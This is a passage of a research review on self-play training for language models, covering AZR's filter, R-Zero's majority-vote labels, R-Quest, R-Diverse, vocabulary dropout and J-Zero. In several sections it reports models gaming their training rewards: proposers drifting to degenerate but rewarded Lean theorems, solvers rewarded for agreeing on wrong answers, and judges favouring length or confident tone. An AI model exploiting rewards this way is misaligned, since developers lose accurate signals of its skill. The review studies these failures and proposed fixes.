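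The second failure can't occur in the small language, where every valid program has exactly one output. Unfiltered solvers rewarded for matching the computer's output stayed near their starting accuracy there, and only those rewarded for agreement collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter determines whether self-play is stable and that no reward they tested was enough without it, but this holds only for their Python runs. They explain the small-language result by saying that the language itself acts as a filter, so a separate one is redundant when the reward uses real answers.

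The small-language results are also less precise because each test had only 150 problems, so differences of several points could be due to chance. One unfiltered run reached 58%, which is hard to distinguish from the 60% to 63% of the filtered runs.

### A better-grounded proposer, a faster collapse

Without the filter, checking the proposer against real outputs made the collapse faster in the Python runs where the solver was rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer with access to the correct outputs tends to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge sooner. This is harmful because the solver is rewarded for agreement even when the shared answer is wrong. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards gave 67% accuracy.

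The effect may not generalize. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how quickly they got there. In the small language, the run with the better-grounded proposer finished ahead of the other, 38% to 18%.

### When the filter leaks

A real filter will sometimes let a bad program through. To test how many such programs training can include and still work, Pu and colleagues made the filter admit a set share of the Python programs it should have rejected. They tried seven shares from 0% to 100%, and rewarded the solver for agreeing with the proposer's own claims.

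At a leak of 5%, there were signs of trouble in training but not in the test scores. The gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy on predicting outputs barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak of 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%.

At a leak of 40%, the model could no longer do the task it had been practising, but its average over all the tests was 32.9%, slightly above its level before training. The average fell below that level only at a leak of 70%. Designers who monitored only the average could therefore miss a complete failure on the trained task.

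These thresholds are rough. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let it leak 5%. This run was about as accurate as the strict one until step 400, but at step 500 its accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the strict run. A 5% leak had seemed harmless when it was present from the start of training, but it was damaging when it began later. This suggests that results vary a good deal between runs, so a 5% leak can't be assumed safe.

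The strict filter gave the best test scores, but it didn't keep supplying the solver with useful problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Progress was fast for the first 160 steps, slower until about step 440 while the solver replayed old problems, and then stopped. Letting more invalid programs through didn't enlarge the pool until after training had collapsed, because most proposals were the wrong difficulty for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside the loop.

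### Valid problems that exploit the reward

Filtering doesn't stop a proposer from learning to produce degenerate tasks, which can be valid and earn a reward but teach little. As evidence, Pu and colleagues cite a theorem-proving experiment by Bailey and colleagues. Its problems were theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof, and its goal was to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible.

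The proposer saw a target theorem that the solver hadn't proved and wrote a related one for practice. Without the model that rated theorems for relevance and clarity, the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, much as in AZR. The reward was zero if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate. Over a long run, the proposer drifted towards the convoluted statements described earlier. More than 80% of its theorems had conclusions made up of statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long.

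Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 65.5% of the targets with this proposer, compared with 67.1% with the rating model. The 1.6-point difference is modest, since they treat gaps below 1.1 points with caution, but the version with the rating model led throughout training. The drift became severe only after about 4 million generated proofs, so a shorter experiment could have missed it.

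Showing the proposer the target theorems mattered more than rating its work. When the researchers removed both, the proposer still found many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better on the targets than when it practised only on them.

The zero rewards at the two extremes can also leave a proposer with nothing to learn from. With one common training algorithm, the solver's attempts at each theorem became so alike that they nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed. Few proposals then earned any reward, and the proposer stopped improving. The solver proved about as many targets as it would have without self-play.

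## R-Zero: mathematics problems with no outside check

AZR can find the right answer to a question about a program by running the program. A mathematics question in ordinary language, such as a puzzle about seating guests at a table, has no program to run. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. The solver attempts each question ten times, and training treats its most common answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct. Nothing outside the system checks whether that answer is right or whether the question makes sense.

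### A vote in place of an answer key

The proposer and solver start as two copies of the same base model and then train separately. R-Zero prompts the proposer to write a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. In each round, the proposer trains for five steps against a frozen solver. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains for 15 steps on the ones that pass a filter.

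If a share p̂ of the ten answers match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5| − repetition penalty)

The reward is highest when half of the answers match. R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and gives each question a penalty equal to its group's share of the batch. The filter keeps questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.

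Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target on the grounds that learnability, p(1 − p), is highest when p, the solver's chance of being right, is 50%. But R-Zero measures only how often the solver's answers agree, so it can't measure p.

The method worked well at first. Three rounds of training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.6 to 49.1 on seven mathematics tests. With an untrained proposer, the score reached only 45.0. Naming the subject in the prompt mattered less than training the proposer. When the researchers stopped asking for mathematics specifically, the 4B model did about as well, and an 8B model did slightly better on average.

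### Two questions that split five to five

The vote can't distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous one, as two invented examples show. The first is valid but hard for a small model: "How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 9?" The answer is 45, but a solver that allows 0 as the first digit will get 55. The second is ambiguous: "In how many ways can Ana pick two different numbers from 1 to 10?" The answer is 45 if the order doesn't matter and 90 if it does.

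| | Valid question | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's ten answers | 45 five times, 55 five times | 45 five times, 90 five times |
| Agreement (p̂) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proposer's reward, before any penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Passes the filter | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer | 45 | None |

Both votes are tied, but one answer still has to become the pseudo-label. If 55 wins the first vote, training rewards the solver for its mistake. Whichever answer wins the second vote, training rewards the solver for making an assumption the question doesn't state. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* describes this as a general limit of the method, since disagreement among answers can't distinguish hard problems from badly posed ones.

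The problem may get worse as the solver improves. A better solver would answer 45 to the first question every time, and the proposer's reward for that question would fall to zero. But greater skill can't determine which reading of the second question is right, so the proposer can keep earning the full reward for it unless training happens to make the solver always choose the same reading.

### Five rounds of drift

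In October 2026, Li and colleagues took 200 R-Zero questions from each of five rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

Huang and colleagues expected the filter to remove many bad questions, because the solver's answers to ambiguous questions often show very low agreement. But in the fifth round, only 27.64% of the questions it kept were valid. If both percentages describe the same pool, a valid question was only about 60% as likely to pass as an invalid one. One plausible reason is that the solver too often gave consistent answers to valid questions, which the filter discarded as too easy.

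Li and colleagues later collected 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training sets, and most had serious flaws. About 29% contained a contradiction, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information.

Researchers tested whether invalid questions harm the solver by preparing two versions of a training set with 1,273 questions. Both versions shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second version while changing their difficulty as little as possible. Solvers trained on the two versions did about equally well at first, then diverged. The final mathematics scores were 49.91 with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the originals. The untrained model scored 46.17, so the solver trained on the original set ended only 0.37 points higher.

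The questions also became repetitive. GPT-5.6-Sol sorted 200 of the fifth round's filtered questions by type of exercise, and three types made up 59.5% of them. Grouping by BLEU missed much of this repetition because the wording varied. It split the largest type into 22 groups, which considerably weakened the penalty. For example, if one type made up 22% of a batch, each of its questions would lose 0.22 if they were all in one group, but only 0.01 if they were split into 22 equal groups.

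R-Zero's mathematics score peaked at 49.10 in the third round of this experiment. By the tenth, it had fallen to 34.60, more than 11 points below the untrained model's score.

### Less accurate labels

The pseudo-labels also became less reliable. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. In a separate check with Google's Gemini, it fell from 71.0% after one round to 48.8% after three and 42.2% after four. The third-round results differ by 14 points, so the exact level is uncertain, but accuracy fell steeply in both checks. Both checks also depend on every question having a right answer, and many questions don't have one.

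Li and colleagues avoided that assumption by counting only valid questions with verified answers. By the tenth round, R-Zero's majority answer was correct on 2.06% of those questions.

Wrong labels don't fully explain why performance falls. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6B model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4B model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. They suspect that performance also falls because a model trained on its own output loses variety and amplifies its biases.

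Using a single network for both roles, as AZR does, worsened the results. The score peaked after one round, and label accuracy fell to 32.6% by the third. The researchers attribute this to a model being overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that declining label quality is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

### Teaching the solver to reject questions

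Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, lets the solver reject invalid questions. Before self-play begins, the solver practises on 1,943 questions from R-Zero's own training sets. GPT-5.6-Sol had marked 1,141 of them invalid and supplied answers for the rest, and people reviewed the cases it could not resolve. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer or for rejecting an invalid question, and loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid one.

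During self-play, the solver checks each new question nine times. If it rejects the question in more than half of those checks, the proposer receives a negative reward and the question is left out of training. Otherwise, the solver answers the question ten more times, and the proposer's reward again depends on how evenly the answers split.

A second check looks for repetition. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others drawn at random from the batch, and a single match cancels the reward. The model decides whether two questions set the same kind of exercise, instead of comparing their words. If a share q of the batch belongs to the same type, the question's chance of passing is about

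(1 − q)⁸

This is 43% for a type that makes up 10% of the batch, but 6% for one that makes up 30%. Common types therefore lose most of their reward, while rare ones usually keep theirs.

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions, round one | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions, later rounds | 49.0% by round ten | 94.5–97.5% from round four |
| Share of the five most common types in training, round five | 69.0% | 24.0% |
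| Majority answers correct on valid questions, round ten | 2.06% | 54.69% |
| Mathematics score, round ten | 34.60 | 51.92 |

The validity check mattered more in long runs. Without it, the score collapsed in the later rounds, whereas removing the repetition check led to a slower decline, and the score stayed above the untrained model's. A stricter repetition check, with 16 comparisons instead of eight, reduced repetition further but lowered the mathematics score. The researchers suggest that it also blocked harder versions of familiar exercises.

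R-Quest does not call a stronger model once self-play begins, but its standard of validity comes from one. In every round, a tenth of the solver's training questions still carry labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. The same model judged the questions in the table for validity, so R-Quest's high rates partly reflect its solver's training to match that model's judgments. The mathematics scores are better evidence because they come from separate tests.

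The solver also rejects many valid questions. In round ten, it rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set. Its average accuracy over valid and invalid questions was 73%, so it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. That test used one attempt per question, and a vote among nine attempts may be more accurate. Losing valid questions matters little if the proposer can easily write more, but it could be a serious loss if the solver tends to reject the hardest ones.

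### Remembering skills and blocking words

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while its questions became more alike. The penalty covers only the current batch, so a proposer can also reuse the previous round's questions without losing any reward.

R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier questions and compares how to solve them. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short program that would solve it, using neutral names like x and y instead of "apples". A second model converts the program into a list of numbers, which the system compares with those of earlier programs. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels may therefore count as repeats. The memory adds this penalty:

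0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

If a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match in the memory and 0.35 on average, it loses 0.25, half of the most it could earn for difficulty in this version. The solver also practises some old questions so it doesn't forget earlier skills.

In Li, He and colleagues' tests, R-Diverse raised the 4B model's mathematics score to 52.59 after five rounds, compared with 49.07 for R-Zero. The advantage may be smaller, because when Li and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse to compare it with R-Quest, its best score was 49.82, against 49.10 for R-Zero. R-Diverse also relies on outside models to identify which questions exercise the same skill, and comparing solution programs doesn't show that a question is valid.

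Vocabulary dropout, which needs no outside model, blocks a new random part of the proposer's vocabulary for each batch. Only the words and symbols needed for formatting are never blocked. The proposer can't settle on one template, because some of the template's words may be blocked next time.

An 8B solver averaged 43.8 on six mathematics tests after five rounds when 25% of the vocabulary was blocked, compared with 39.4 without blocking. A 4B solver gained one point when 15% was blocked but lost almost two when 25% was. The larger model is apparently better at writing sensible questions with a smaller vocabulary.

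*Vocabulary Dropout* also shows how early designers may need to act. Most of the narrowing in the unmodified proposer's questions happened between the first and second rounds, while a standard measure of word overlap stayed flat. Blocking words kept the questions more varied, but with or without it, the share of the proposer's own answers that were correct fell to between 32% and 39% by the end. The 8B proposer still produced about twice as many usable questions with correct answers when words were blocked, because far more of its questions were of suitable difficulty.

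*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the vote for questions about images. Human raters had found that 24% of majority-vote labels and 18% of labels from a model judge were wrong. Instead, a model describes each image in a structured record, such as a list of objects and their positions. The researchers hand-wrote fixed programs that turn the record into a question and compute the answer, and the model checks each fact that the answer depends on. Raters found 94% of these answers correct. The designers regain control of the task space, but the system can ask only the kinds of question that their programs cover.

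### A case where variety increased

A trained proposer's questions are not always less varied than those produced by prompting alone. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a 3B model only a short prompt describing a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. The proposer earns a reward of 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 otherwise. As in R-Zero, the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label.

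The researchers compared arithmetic problems that the proposer wrote one at a time during training with 6,400 problems that the model wrote beforehand, in groups of 16, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. The problems written during training were substantially more varied, and the solver learned more from them. One early problem was 563 + 247 − 189, while later ones included brackets, division and powers. The researchers think that a reward gives a model a more concrete idea of difficulty than an instruction to be "diverse" or "difficult".

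With self-play, accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79.1% to 94.8%. Most of this gain did not depend on training the proposer, since a version that never updated it reached 93.4%, and the gap between the two versions was within the variation between runs. The gap was larger on programming problems, at 39.1% with a trained proposer and 34.3% with an untrained one.

These results are compatible with the drift in R-Zero, because Chen and colleagues compared two ways of producing problems, while Li and colleagues compared early rounds with later ones. A trained proposer can outperform a fixed set and still become narrower over time. Invalid questions are also less likely in arithmetic, because almost any expression has exactly one value.

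Even here, the vote can reward a wrong answer. One of the published problems is 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver dropped the fraction after the division and answered 235. If most of its attempts did the same, 235 would become the pseudo-label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reinforce its own consistent errors. They also had to adjust their prompts by hand, and they have no safeguard to ensure the questions are reasonable, safe or relevant.

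### Tasks with no right answer

A majority vote is no use for poems or personal advice, because good responses needn't match. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a judge that scores each response and is also trained during self-play. The solver's reward is the judge's score, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's average score is low. The solver trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, much as R-Zero selects questions where the answers disagree.

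The paper's title includes the phrase "from Zero Data", but the judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model that had already learned from preference data. People's preferences therefore enter the loop through the judge before the first task. Further training uses pairs of responses that the researchers expect to differ in quality:

- The solver's response should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver has trained to respond well.
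- A response assembled from answers to several smaller questions should be better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these expectations with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude preferred the solver's response in 87.9% of the decided comparisons in the first round and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both models. It preferred the assembled response 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth. If Claude's judgements were right, most of the pairs with an assembled response trained the judge towards the wrong preference for three rounds. In later rounds, Claude preferred the assembled response about 70% to 80% of the time.

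The method still improved throughout ten rounds. The 4B model's average on three tests of open-ended tasks rose from 9.58 to 20.81, compared with 16.37 when the judge was frozen. The version with the frozen judge improved at a similar rate for three rounds and then levelled off, which supports the researchers' view that a fixed judge eventually stops distinguishing good responses from bad ones. The difference was smaller on tests with checkable answers (54.38 against 52.72).

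J-Zero has weaknesses that these scores may not reveal. It uses the same kind of word-based repetition penalty as R-Zero, so its proposer could also repeat a task in new words. An assembled response is likely to be longer than a single attempt, so the judge might learn to prefer longer responses.

Judges already have trouble with superficial features. In a November 2026 review of self-play, Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples where length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. Without a rubric, a written list of what to look for, the models picked the better response between 36% and 54% of the time on average, no better than guessing. With one, they did so 64% to 84% of the time.

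The review found that most self-play research is in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In open-ended work, the proposer has no success rate for gauging what the solver can already do, so it may alternate between trivial tasks and far too hard ones. It may also favour familiar, tidy tasks over unusual ones, such as those involving a subtle metaphor. Rubrics give designers a standard they can read and change, but somebody has to decide what belongs in them. Even with a rubric, the best judge in the test was wrong 16% of the time.
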